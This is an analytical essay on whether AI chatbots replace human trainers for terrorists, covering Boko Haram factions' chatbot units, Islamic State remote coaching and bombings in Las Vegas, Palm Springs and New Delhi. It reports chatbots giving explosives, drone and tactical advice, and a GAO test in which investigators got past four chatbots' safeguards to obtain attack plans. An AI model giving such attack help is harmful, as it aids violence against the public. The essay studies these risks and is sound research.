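Not all of Mueller's reasons for the failures would apply to chatbots. A chatbot can judge its user's competence no better than a remote coach can. But much of the FBI's success came from plotters who went looking for other jihadists and found an informant. Someone who only wants technical answers and gets them from a chatbot has no need to contact other jihadists.

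### Khorasan's coaches

Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, known as Khorasan Province, has since become its most active organiser of attacks abroad. Dass reports that by 2024 around 80 foreigners in the branch were thought to be working on such plots. By then the Washington Institute had counted at least 15 plots abroad by the branch, nine of them well advanced. Central Asians, particularly Tajiks, played a large part. In 2020 German police arrested four Tajiks who were plotting against American and NATO bases and receiving instructions from an operative over Telegram. In December 2023 Kyrgyz authorities stopped two 16-year-olds who they said had been recruited online, and found instructions for explosives and messages from recruiters on their phones.

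People in Iraq have also continued to teach explosives by message. In 2021 German police arrested two 16-year-old Syrians over a bomb plot. An alleged explosives expert in Iraq had been advising at least one of them on the device and the target. Unlike the coaches in many earlier plots, this one reportedly had real expertise, but the arrests came too soon to show what the pupil had learned.

The branch's deadliest attacks reportedly involved men trained in person rather than beginners coached remotely. According to Iranian government reports, one of the two suicide bombers who killed more than 90 people in Kerman in January 2024 first contacted the group through Telegram, but then trained at a camp in Afghanistan. The man who attacked the Shah Cheragh shrine in Shiraz in 2023 had allegedly trained in Afghanistan for three months.

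The March 2024 attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, which killed more than 130 people, is harder to classify. One suspect said in a video of his interrogation that a preacher had contacted him through Telegram and offered him money, but the suspects appeared in court with visible injuries. Russian investigators also linked the gunmen to a network in Dagestan, where raids turned up weapons and explosives. Dass thinks remote direction probably played a part, but existing networks likely contributed significantly.

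American investigators handled a simpler case that October. Nasir Ahmad Tawhedi, an Afghan living in Oklahoma, had been discussing an election-day mass shooting with an Islamic State contact online. He still needed rifles, and the people who sold them to him were working for the FBI. He pleaded guilty in June 2025.

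## Boko Haram's factions and their chatbots

Islamic State's remote coaches mostly wrote to strangers in countries where the group held no ground. In north-east Nigeria, it has a branch with camps and thousands of fighters, and it has sent instructors there in person. Former members told Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, that from about 2023 some of these instructors taught commanders to use chatbots. Her study, published in July 2026, is the fullest account of an armed organisation using conversational AI. By then the movement had been learning from foreigners for more than a decade, so some of its members could compare asking a chatbot with asking a person.

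### Earlier lessons from abroad

Boko Haram grew out of an Islamist sect in the city of Maiduguri in the early 2000s and has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the toll at about 43,000 dead and 3.1 million displaced around Lake Chad.

After Nigerian forces crushed the sect's 2009 uprising, some survivors looked for help abroad. A UN mission reported in January 2012 that members had trained in Mali the previous summer, in the camps of al-Qaeda's North African branch. Niger had arrested seven others on their way to Mali with documents on making explosives and contact details for people in that branch. They apparently still wanted to meet someone even though they had written instructions. In August 2011 a suicide car bomber killed at least 23 people at the UN's offices in Abuja, the capital. Nigeria's security service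 blamed a commander, Mamman Nur, who it said had recently returned from Somalia, where the jihadist group al-Shabaab was fighting the government.

Foreign training does not explain all of this. The group had already claimed bombings that killed dozens of people in Jos on Christmas Eve 2010. It attacked the national police headquarters in Abuja, also with a car bomb, in June 2011, when the training in Mali can barely have begun. As in Mindanao, the teachers were helping a group that already had bomb-makers and was becoming more ambitious.

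Boko Haram's leader, Abubakar Shekau, pledged allegiance to Islamic State in 2015. *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), dates the present split to 2016. One faction, known as Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), kept the tie to Islamic State. Shekau and his followers went back to the movement's older Arabic name, which outsiders shorten to JAS. The two factions have often fought each other.

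Membership of Islamic State gave ISWAP access to foreign expertise, so it had less need to bargain for it than the groups RAND studied. Visiting instructors still had to reach its camps, though. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*, Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026) discuss how commanders who captured army weapons they did not recognise used to write to contacts in Islamic State and wait for a reply or a trainer.

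Drone skills spread in a similar way. UN reports suggest that ISWAP invited Islamic State trainers from the Middle East to teach drone tactics, according to the Washington Examiner's *ISIS on the march in Nigeria after years on defense*. ISWAP had used drones to film and scout for years before it attacked an army base with armed ones in December 2024.

Members who left the movement have also taken their skills with them. HumAngle's *They Once Fought For Boko Haram. Now They Fight For Nigeria* describes members who did not want to stay around Lake Chad but did not trust the government enough to surrender. Since at least 2020, some have moved to north-western and central Nigeria, where a number became trainers or bomb-makers.

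### Who talked to Juelich

Juelich's study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, takes its title from a former commander's remark. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. Press reports disagree about when the interviews took place, but her later article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026), dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. Most of what the men described happened in 2023 and 2024, though *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report published by eNCA, says that one of them could speak about 2025.

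ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes the people Juelich interviewed as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Ordinary fighters could have told her much less, because their leaders kept them away from the AI tools. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

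Most earlier research on jihadists and AI relied on what their supporters posted online, so it mainly found propaganda. That method misses private uses, such as asking a chatbot how to repair a captured weapon. Interviews can reveal these uses, but they depend on what people remember and choose to tell.

### Instructors with laptops

Former ISWAP members described repeated visits by foreign instructors between 2023 and 2025, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The instructors supplied laptops, helped set up accounts, showed commanders how to question the AI tools and gave further help afterwards.

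In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander describes a workshop that he places in 2023 or 2024. Dozens of men gathered around a big screen while outsiders they called "the white guys" taught them. The commander saw the logo of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for the first time that day. Chow thinks the instructors probably belonged to Islamic State's network, but nobody has publicly identified them.

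ASIS International reports that Islamic State operatives taught at several locations and online, and supplied paid subscriptions. JAS also received AI training, through different jihadist contacts. Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State, because the organisation spreads technical skills among them. However, all her interviewees came from Nigeria's factions.

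The commanders needed visiting instructors to learn to use chatbots, even though chatbots are designed for people with no training. Few people around Lake Chad use the internet, and the commanders first needed devices, connections and foreign subscriptions. The instructors also seem to have persuaded senior men that chatbots were worth having.

Training in AI use also reached more people than the older kind of training. Jemaah Islamiyah's officer course in Mindanao took eighteen months to train seventeen cadets, while the AI instructors could address 30 to 50 leaders at once. The two kinds of training are not equivalent, because learning to question a chatbot does not teach a commander to shoot or to lead men. But an instructor with only a few days in a camp could teach leaders a skill that would stay useful for a long time and help with any subject that came up later.

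### Questions up, answers down

Both factions then set up units to work with the chatbots. The units had between five and 20 people each, according to ASIS International. Members worked behind the front line, asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other commanders. They also managed the accounts, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

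The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that leaders chose trusted members in senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. These men could ask precise questions and had some chance of noticing bad answers.

Only commanders of middle rank and above could use the tools themselves. Ordinary fighters passed their questions up the ranks and received answers back, so the leaders did the vetting that a chatbot cannot do. The factions already restricted phones and the internet in much the same way. In the conversation with Byman and colleagues, Juelich says they do this because they rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers.

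One drawback of the system is that a fighter who notices something wrong has to describe it to a commander, who may describe it to the unit, which describes it to the chatbot. Remote coaches already depended on the learner's own report, but here the report passes through several people first. However, a gun specialist in the unit may know what to ask the fighter before consulting the chatbot. Members apparently wrote mostly in English and Arabic, which would also have shut out many fighters, even though Juelich found that the models score fairly well in Hausa, a main language of northern Nigeria.

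HSToday reports that this structure makes the capability more durable than the knowledge of any single member. That is probably true of the larger units, since a unit of 20 could lose two people and carry on, whereas the explosives course on the Shumukh forum ended when its two teachers disappeared. A unit of five is more fragile. Both factions also relied on outsiders for accounts and payments, and an army that found a unit would cut off a whole district's access at once.

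### Eighteen deaths to learn a jump

In the best-known episode, trenches around a Nigerian military base stopped an ISWAP assault on motorcycles. Some of the men had seen a film of motorcycles jumping over bridges, and commanders asked a chatbot how to do the same. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that mechanics then did the technical work and fighters practised. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the jump. A former member told Juelich that the fighters could jump the next time they attacked.

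The chatbot's advice was explicit knowledge, and the idea for the jump came from the film. The rest was tacit knowledge that riders had to learn by practising the jump, and most of those we know about died trying. If the eight and the eighteen were everyone who trained, more than two in three were killed. The rate was lower if others trained and gave up. In the second class of Jemaah Islamiyah's officer course, which had experienced instructors, three of the fifteen men died in accidents. The comparison is rough, because jumping a motorcycle is probably more dangerous than most of what those cadets did, but it gives an idea of how unusual the riders' losses were.

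An experienced stunt rider could have watched each attempt and told a man he was not ready. Nobody is reported to have done this for ISWAP's riders, and a chatbot could only have responded to what commanders told it. Without the chatbot's advice, more men might have died, or commanders might have dropped the idea, sparing the eighteen fighters who died. We can't tell which from the story, since no other group of riders tried to learn from the film alone.

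ISWAP could also withstand losses that would have wiped out a cell of four long before it had trained eight riders. Chatbots leave the practice to the user, so an organisation that can survive many failures will get more from the same advice than a lone plotter.

The effect of the jump is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) provisionally links the second assault to an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, when fighters on motorcycles crossed defensive trenches. A contemporary Nigerian news report does not mention AI, and according to its headline the state's governor praised the military for a "decisive defeat" of the attackers. If the link is right, the riders got past the trench but their side still lost. However, the date is an editor's inference, and the story of how the riders trained comes only from Juelich's interviews, which the many press reports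 repeat.

### Other uses of the chatbots

Former members told Juelich that they had also used chatbots for several other problems. The table shows where help came from before and what they said changed.

| Problem | Earlier sources of help | Chatbots' reported part | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar captured weapons | Islamic State contacts and visiting trainers | Identifying and maintaining them | Less waiting |
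| Armed drones | Experiments, the internet, foreign assistance | Answers to specific technical questions | ISWAP mastered a skill it had struggled with |
| Explosives | Foreign training and trial and error | Advice on design | Stronger explosions, and some deaths in experiments |
| Size of attacking units | Commanders' experience | Advice on tactics and reviews after attacks | Fewer losses, by members' own account |
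| Army trenches | None reported | Advice on jumping | Eight riders could jump, 18 died |

The claim about captured weapons is the easiest to believe, because armies write manuals for their equipment and commanders could see whether a weapon worked afterwards. The time saved is also clearest here, since commanders had previously waited for a reply from abroad. But a search engine might have found much of the same information, and nobody has compared the two.

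The former members contradicted one another about explosives. One commander said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Others recalled that men had died in experiments after following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the men had carried them out badly. Learning from manuals alone often leaves the same uncertainty, because a bomb-maker who dies cannot explain his mistake. Members knew that the chatbots' answers could be false, and one said they sometimes had to "supplement with our brain".

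The evidence on tactics is weaker. A former fighter recalled that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI had taught them that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. Sending fewer men reduces losses whoever gives the advice, so a better test is whether the smaller units achieved as much. By contrast, Liam Karr, an analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner in May 2026, describes ISWAP gathering larger forces for single attacks and striking at night, after the army concentrated its troops in big fortified camps. Both accounts could be true if the large forces consist of small, coordinated units, or if the tactics changed between 2024 and 2026. Still, an insurgency more than fifteen years old would probably have learned from losing 60 men in one attack without a chatbot's help.

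Drones are the most interesting case because members credited AI for a skill that was new to ISWAP. They had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign assistance, but Juelich says AI ultimately supplied the specific answers they needed. The help that comes last tends to get most of the credit, and ISWAP's drone-makers may have understood the chatbot's answers only because of what the foreigners had already taught them.

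### How much to trust the accounts

Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that it enabled attacks they could not otherwise have carried out. In the conversation with Byman and colleagues, she says there are many confounding variables even when a group has visibly become more powerful. Over the same two years, Islamic State also sent ISWAP drone trainers, and the Nigerian army changed its own tactics.

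One sentence from her study seems to go further. According to that sentence, as quoted by ASIS International, parallel improvements "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, which no single improvement would have made possible. If all of these improvements came from AI, this would mean that AI made some attacks possible. The interviews cannot support that claim, because foreign instructors, money and experience were improving too. A safer reading is that small gains add up.

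The men may have had reasons to distort their accounts. Some may have wanted to impress a foreign researcher with how advanced their group was. Others may have found it easier to say that a machine gave the advice than that they had worked out how to kill more people themselves. Commanders who had invested in the units had reason to think them worthwhile. These motives don't make the accounts false, and the men also described embarrassing failures, which people rarely invent. But their reports of what happened, such as that a workshop took place or a unit existed, deserve more trust than their judgements about why an explosion was larger.

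The best corroboration is that members of both factions, ISWAP and JAS, described similar arrangements. The factions are enemies and got their AI training from different contacts, so neither simply copied the other's story. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that such evidence is imperfect by itself but could become very valuable alongside intelligence reporting and the companies' own data.

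Interviews with survivors miss some failures, since no one can ask the eighteen riders what they thought of the advice. Juelich also spoke only to people who had left, most of them before the end of 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than today's. Safeguards did not reliably stop the factions in that period. The companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards, but Juelich notes that American government investigators obtained viable attack plans from four leading chatbots in 2026.

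Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist organisations at American University, guesses that AI improves some activities of some groups by 5 or 10 per cent, perhaps 20 in places. Her estimate fits one side of the wider dispute, which expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as CSIS puts it. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* likewise treats the interviews as evidence that ISWAP has sharpened abilities it already had. Juelich mostly agrees about the present, but she argues that small gains can enable a group to solve a problem that had long defeated it, as ISWAP did with drones.

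### Did the chatbots replace the foreigners?

The interviews support two readings. In one, chatbots complement trainers. Foreign instructors introduced the chatbots, supplied the equipment and remained available when something went wrong. Experienced specialists staffed the units. Members told Juelich that their main limitation was a shortage of people with technical expertise. If chatbots had made experts unnecessary, this shortage would probably not have limited the factions so much.

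In the other reading, chatbots substitute for trainers in at least part of their work. Commanders used to send questions about weapons to Islamic State or save them for the next visitor, and now they get an immediate answer from a chatbot. Juelich told AFP that fighters had long used the internet and consulted veterans, but that the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new. She also describes the chatbots as a round-the-clock operational assistant. Explaining and answering questions as they arise are two of the six jobs that trainers do.

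These readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different people and tasks. An instructor who teaches thirty commanders to use a chatbot makes his visit more effective, but those commanders may then send fewer questions to another expert in Syria or Iraq. Chatbots would complement the instructor and replace some of the correspondence. Stopping the instructor would then matter more, and intelligence services would have fewer messages like Zazi's to intercept.

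Explosives work probably fits the complement reading better than weapons maintenance does. The bomb-makers in the units had years of experience, often passed down from men who had trained abroad, so they could apply a chatbot's advice and judge some of it. The interviews cannot show whether a novice with the same account would have got a stronger explosion or just an accident, because the factions did not let novices near the tools.

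The motorcycle jump fits neither reading neatly, because ISWAP had no trainer for the chatbot to replace. It explained to commanders a subject that none of their foreign contacts is known to have taught. If chatbots have a distinctive effect on groups like this, it may be on tasks that nobody in the network knows how to do. The example also suggests how much can go wrong when a group learns such a task from explanations without a teacher. Some former members told Juelich they were open to mass-casualty weapons, another field in which the group has no known experts, though its use of AI has stayed conventional.

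### Evidence that would separate the readings

The simplest evidence of whether chatbots are replacing trainers would be a record of instructors' visits. Suppose, for illustration, that Islamic State sent ISWAP ten weapons and explosives instructors a year before 2023. If it now sends four and the fighters' equipment works as well as before, something has replaced the other six. If it still sends ten and the fighters learn twice as much from each, chatbots are probably complementing the teaching. A drop in visits alone would prove little, since travel may have become harder or ISWAP may have trained enough men of its own. Investigators would also need to know what the visitors taught.

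The questions that the factions send to foreign experts would be more revealing. Phones and laptops seized from commanders may hold such messages from before and after the units began work. If chatbots are replacing the experts, the factions should send fewer questions abroad about maintenance and basic explosives, and the questions they still send should be harder. If the factions keep sending the same questions and also ask the chatbots new ones, the chatbots are adding to the experts' help rather than replacing it.

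Account suspensions would also make a good test, because AI companies know when they happened. If ISWAP's commanders went back to writing to foreign contacts in the following weeks, that would suggest the chatbots had taken over those contacts' work. If nothing changed, the chatbots may have mattered less than members believed, or the units may have had other accounts. Hersman wants an arrangement for cleared officials and company representatives to share such data, because each now holds only part of it. Without that, neither can connect an unusual account seen by the company with an unusual message seen by the intelligence service.

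The training also reached different places at different times. Researchers with good local records could compare districts where commanders learned early with those where they learned late, looking at how long captured weapons took to reappear in attacks, how many of the group's own men died in accidents, and how often its bombs failed. If these measures changed in each district shortly after the training, the change would be hard to attribute to the wider course of the war. It would still combine the effect of the chatbots with that of the instructors, who might have given other advice while they were there. ISWAP received both in-person and online training, so records of the online-only training would help separate the two effects.

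Comparing ISWAP with al-Shabaab would be cruder but may be possible sooner. Bacon, who recently visited Mogadishu, told Byman and colleagues that al-Shabaab members learned about drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen and are now teaching others. She thinks the group is somewhat behind ISWAP in using AI, partly because any organisation finds it hard to adopt two technologies at once, and partly because American air strikes make it wary of phones and the internet. Al-Shabaab therefore gives some idea of how quickly an experienced group learns to use drones from human teachers with little help from chatbots. If it learns about as fast as ISWAP did, the men who credited AI for ISWAP's drones probably overstated its role. But because the two groups have different enemies and suppliers, a difference in speed would be harder to interpret than a similar pace.

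Bacon also suggests watching groups founded now, which will build their habits around AI. ISWAP's commanders had years of fighting and foreign instruction before they started using chatbots. If such a new group learned to make reliable weapons without veterans or foreign allies, that would be much stronger evidence that a chatbot can replace a trainer.

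## Individual plotters who consulted chatbots

Boko Haram's factions had specialists use their chatbots, and those specialists could check at least some of the answers, but a person plotting alone has nobody to check the answers. Researchers have begun to count plotters who used chatbots, and in a few cases police or prosecutors have described what the plotters asked.

### What the counts include

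The narrower count comes from *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague. The paper reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyse twelve violent plots in which the plotters had support from chatbots. They focus on operational use, meaning help with an attack itself, rather than on people who had only made propaganda with AI.

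Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker is broader and covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so it could include a school shooter with no political cause. It held more than 30 public cases in which AI "acted as an operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools, according to *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), a July notice from Deutscher Präventionstag, Germany's crime prevention congress. The tracker links its cases to more than 70 deaths.

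The death toll does not measure how much the AI helped. If a man has a chatbot correct the spelling in his manifesto and then shoots ten people, the toll rises by ten. Neither count is a rate, because both leave out plots from the same period in which nobody used AI. Both would grow even if plotters were taking up chatbots only as fast as everyone else. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, who counted Islamic State's remotely coached plots, said he expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way but doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous.

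Knowing what share of plotters got technical help from chatbots, rather than ideas, research on targets or help with writing, would help show whether chatbots replace trainers. The tracker's public summary does not include that figure, but sorting eight of the better-known cases by hand gives a rough idea.

Three of the eight cases involved nothing technical, as far as anyone has reported. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him. ASIS International reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before he stabbed three classmates in May 2025. The suspect in California's Pacific Palisades fire used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and asked it about legal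 responsibility for a fire.

In two more cases the kind of help is unclear. Canadian police allege that a teenager they arrested in Montreal in August 2026 used AI in planning a school attack, but have released few details. The family of a child wounded in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance".

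That leaves Las Vegas, Palm Springs and New Delhi, where officials have said the plotters asked chatbots technical questions. So three of the eight cases involved technical help, or at most five. This fraction is uncertain because these are the cases that attracted attention, and a chatbot's part in a bombing is more newsworthy than its part in a stabbing. All three technical cases involved explosives, the subject where Kenney thought reading leaves the widest gap.

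### A soldier in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured six other people. In his notes, he called it a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country.

Livelsberger had far more relevant experience than the recruits Islamic State coached online. According to Fortune (2025), he had deployed twice to Afghanistan. Special forces teams include demolition specialists, who normally teach their teammates some of the basics. Police found no handler and concluded that he had acted alone.

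He asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and a point of state law, and, according to ASIS International, about how to evade the police. Scripps News reported OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had given him "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against illegal activity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the questions that police described have short factual answers, which a search engine is good at finding.

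Livelsberger had been around weapons for most of his adult life and already knew much of what a beginner would have to ask, so it is hard to see what difference AI made. The local sheriff nevertheless called its use a "game-changer".

However, an official of the ATF, the federal agency that investigates bombings, said at the time that the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with Livelsberger's military experience. If so, neither the army nor ChatGPT had made Livelsberger an expert bomb-maker. He may also not have wanted to build anything more destructive, since he thought of the attack as a stunt.

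The public may never see the whole record. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, the Defense Department classified Livelsberger's manifesto eight days after the explosion, which ended the local investigation and passed the case to federal authorities. The website was summarising the 78-page review that the Las Vegas police published in November 2025.

### Two men in a Californian garage

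Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and destroyed the building. Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it. An FBI official said it was probably the largest bombing scene the bureau had dealt with in Southern California.

Of the three cases, Bartkus's is the one where a chatbot could most plausibly have replaced a teacher. He had no known military training and no handler, and his bomb worked. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that in late January, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus was researching how to cause powerful explosions.

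The same announcement describes a human partner, Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state who shared Bartkus's beliefs. Park allegedly sent him materials and then came to stay from 25 January to 8 February. Bartkus had used the AI application three days before Park arrived. During the visit, the two men spent time in a detached garage "running experiments", according to an FBI affidavit.

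Park does not seem to have been a trainer. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) quotes an FBI official who described Park and Bartkus as equals who had found each other in internet forums. Park allegedly had his own written instructions. Bartkus had long built rockets, and law enforcement sources told the newspaper that he was skilled at assembling explosive devices.

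Bartkus therefore had a practical hobby, a companion who could watch and comment, a place to work and several months to correct mistakes. Apart from the companion, this resembles Breivik's situation in 2011, when there were no chatbots. The conversation that prosecutors cite took place during the reading stage, before the experiments with Park. A manual would probably have been enough at that stage, and the pair apparently had one.

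Bartkus may have learned more from AI than the announcement reveals. Prosecutors had charged Park with supplying materials, so they had no reason to explain how Bartkus had educated himself. If he had described a failed experiment to the chatbot and received a correct diagnosis, the chatbot would have done some of the correcting that a trainer does, which neither a manual nor a search engine can do. Officials have released nothing that describes such an exchange. Park died in federal custody in June 2025, Good Morning America (2025) reported, so no trial will reveal more.

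### A cell of doctors in New Delhi

On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi. The Week (2026) reports that the explosion killed 11 people and the driver, Umer un Nabi, and injured 29 others. Nabi was a Kashmiri doctor who taught at Al Falah University in Faridabad, just outside the capital. India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) says that from early 2022 he was reviving a dormant offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. In May 2026 it filed a 7,500-page chargesheet, the formal statement of its case, accusing ten people, including Nabi. ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets three more in Red Fort blast case* (2026) reports that the agency added three people in June. No court has yet tested these allegations.

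Nabi's associate Jasir Bilal Wani, whom the NIA calls the cell's "in-house engineer", allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to research rockets and improvised bombs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*. Indian officials called this "terror engineering". But his only widely reported question was about rockets, and a car bomb killed the people near the Red Fort.

Wani could also ask people for help. Daily Excelsior's *Delhi Red Fort Blast* reports that Nabi did his own research, guided Wani, gave him two drones to improve and paid for parts he ordered. The two tested rockets with other members of the group in a Kashmiri forest, and the group tested a different kind of bomb in another forest. The NIA says a paediatrician, whom the police have not caught, was deeply involved in making and testing bombs at the university.

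Singh's *Delhi blast* cites an Indian Express report that a suspected foreign handler also sent 42 instructional videos over encrypted apps to another of the doctors, Muzammil Ahmad Ganai. According to the NIA, another member was in touch with handlers and carried weapons and cash for the group. Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast* adds that the cell trained its members at meetings in Kashmir and around Delhi. The Week reports that Nabi also planned to travel to Afghanistan to build the network. The leader of the 2016 Hyderabad cell had likewise hoped to go to Syria.

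The Hyderabad men could not follow the one video their handler sent. The Delhi group, which consulted ChatGPT, did much better, but it also had more videos, several members with a scientific education, at least two years to prepare, rooms at a university and forests to practise in. Any of these could account for the difference.

After his arrest, Wani built working rockets for investigators in front of a bomb disposal team. This is good evidence that he had the skill by then, but it doesn't show where he got it. The attack is also a poor test of the cell's abilities, because the NIA believes that Nabi had not settled on a date and panicked after police arrested several others.

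### Who did the trainer's work

The table shows who or what reportedly did each of a trainer's six jobs in the three cases.

| Trainer's job | Las Vegas | Palm Springs | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | The army, ChatGPT | AI chat application, written instructions | Nabi, videos, YouTube, ChatGPT |
| Demonstrates | The army, in general terms | Nobody known | Videos from a handler |
| Watches and corrects | Nobody | Park, as an equal | Other members of the cell |
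| Answers questions | ChatGPT | AI chat application, perhaps Park | Nabi, ChatGPT, perhaps the handler |
| Supplies materials and contacts | Nobody | Park | Other members and handlers |
| Vets and disciplines | Nobody | Nobody | Nabi |

AI appears only in the rows for explaining and answering questions, and each plotter had another way to get an explanation. Livelsberger used a chatbot instead of a search engine, and Bartkus probably used one instead of a search engine or a manual. Wani used one alongside YouTube, in a cell where people also taught one another. The Pirkkala attacker used a knife, so the chatbot did not replace any of a trainer's work.

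GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, similarly found in a review of three public cases that AI had not supplied any technique that would have been hard to get elsewhere. Dass told DW that lone attackers now get some of the support from ChatGPT that they would once have sought from Islamic State's remote coaches, but he would not say that humans had been replaced. This fits the record of those coaches, who gave more encouragement than instruction.

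Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, makes the best argument on the other side. He told DW that having "a bomb-making coach" is very different from finding a bomb-making manual. He concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he expects people who lack time or ability to get much further, much faster with such help. He is right to distinguish a coach from a manual, but the details officials have published about the three bombings look more like a handful of searches than coaching.

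Still, the cases can't show that Hadley is wrong. He worries about people without time or ability, and none of the three cases fits that description. Livelsberger was a professional soldier, Bartkus had built rockets for years, and the Delhi cell was full of doctors. Skilled people may be overrepresented because they are more likely to get as far as an explosion. They may also get more out of a chatbot, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, as Boko Haram's bomb-makers sometimes could. If so, a plotter's background and his use of AI would both contribute to the result, and a single bombing couldn't show how much each mattered.

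Useful evidence would come from beginners who asked a chatbot for technical help and then failed, or unexpectedly succeeded. Such failures seldom become public. One became known only because Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports.

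### Plans as text

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that investigators randomly assigned each system either a bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them. In under 12 hours each system produced a written plan with a target, location, time and method.

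GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but was impressed that the systems combined it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim of uplift needs a baseline, and GAO's summary mentions no second team that did the same work with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is probably an estimate. There were also only four runs, one for each system, which is enough to show that the systems can produce such plans but not how often they do.

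To check the plans, investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. A bomb squad commander can judge whether a plan would work if a competent person carried it out, but can't tell from the text how a beginner would manage. The test did not involve any beginners. Government investigators who test security for a living typed the questions, and GAO notes that the time taken could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

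Earlier plotters also managed the written plan better than any other part of an attack. In 2010, Faisal Shahzad had a target, a date, a method and five days of instruction, but his bomb did not explode. The two students who left suitcase bombs on German trains in 2006 had a target, a date and a method, but no instruction. GAO's plans would have given these men what they already had, along with technical instructions they might or might not have been able to follow.

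The plans could help a beginner more with avoiding police attention, and both bomb plans included advice on this. Such advice is mostly explicit knowledge, and plotters have often been caught through elementary mistakes. But Holbrook's British pair had downloaded plenty of security advice and did not follow it.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous". That seems right as a judgement about what chatbots will write. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, so repeating it might give different results.

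Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark has the same limit on a larger scale. ICCT's summary says that a third of the models gave helpful responses, but the benchmark found that a third of the responses were helpful, and the same model may refuse one request and answer the next. The breakdown by subject is more informative. According to DW, the models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives. They were therefore stricter about explosives, where a plotter most needs a trainer, than about knives, which require hardly any training.

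### Chat logs as evidence

Chat records became public as evidence in all three bombings. Las Vegas police extracted Livelsberger's chat history from one of his phones, and it helped confirm that he had acted alone. The FBI cited Bartkus's records in its affidavit against Park, and the NIA included Wani's question in its chargesheet. DW quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings "increasingly document chat logs" in which suspects ask for instructions or justification.

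A chatbot log is more useful to a prosecutor than a manual on a seized laptop. It records the wording and date of the suspect's questions, which can help to prove intent, and it shows what the suspect did not yet understand.

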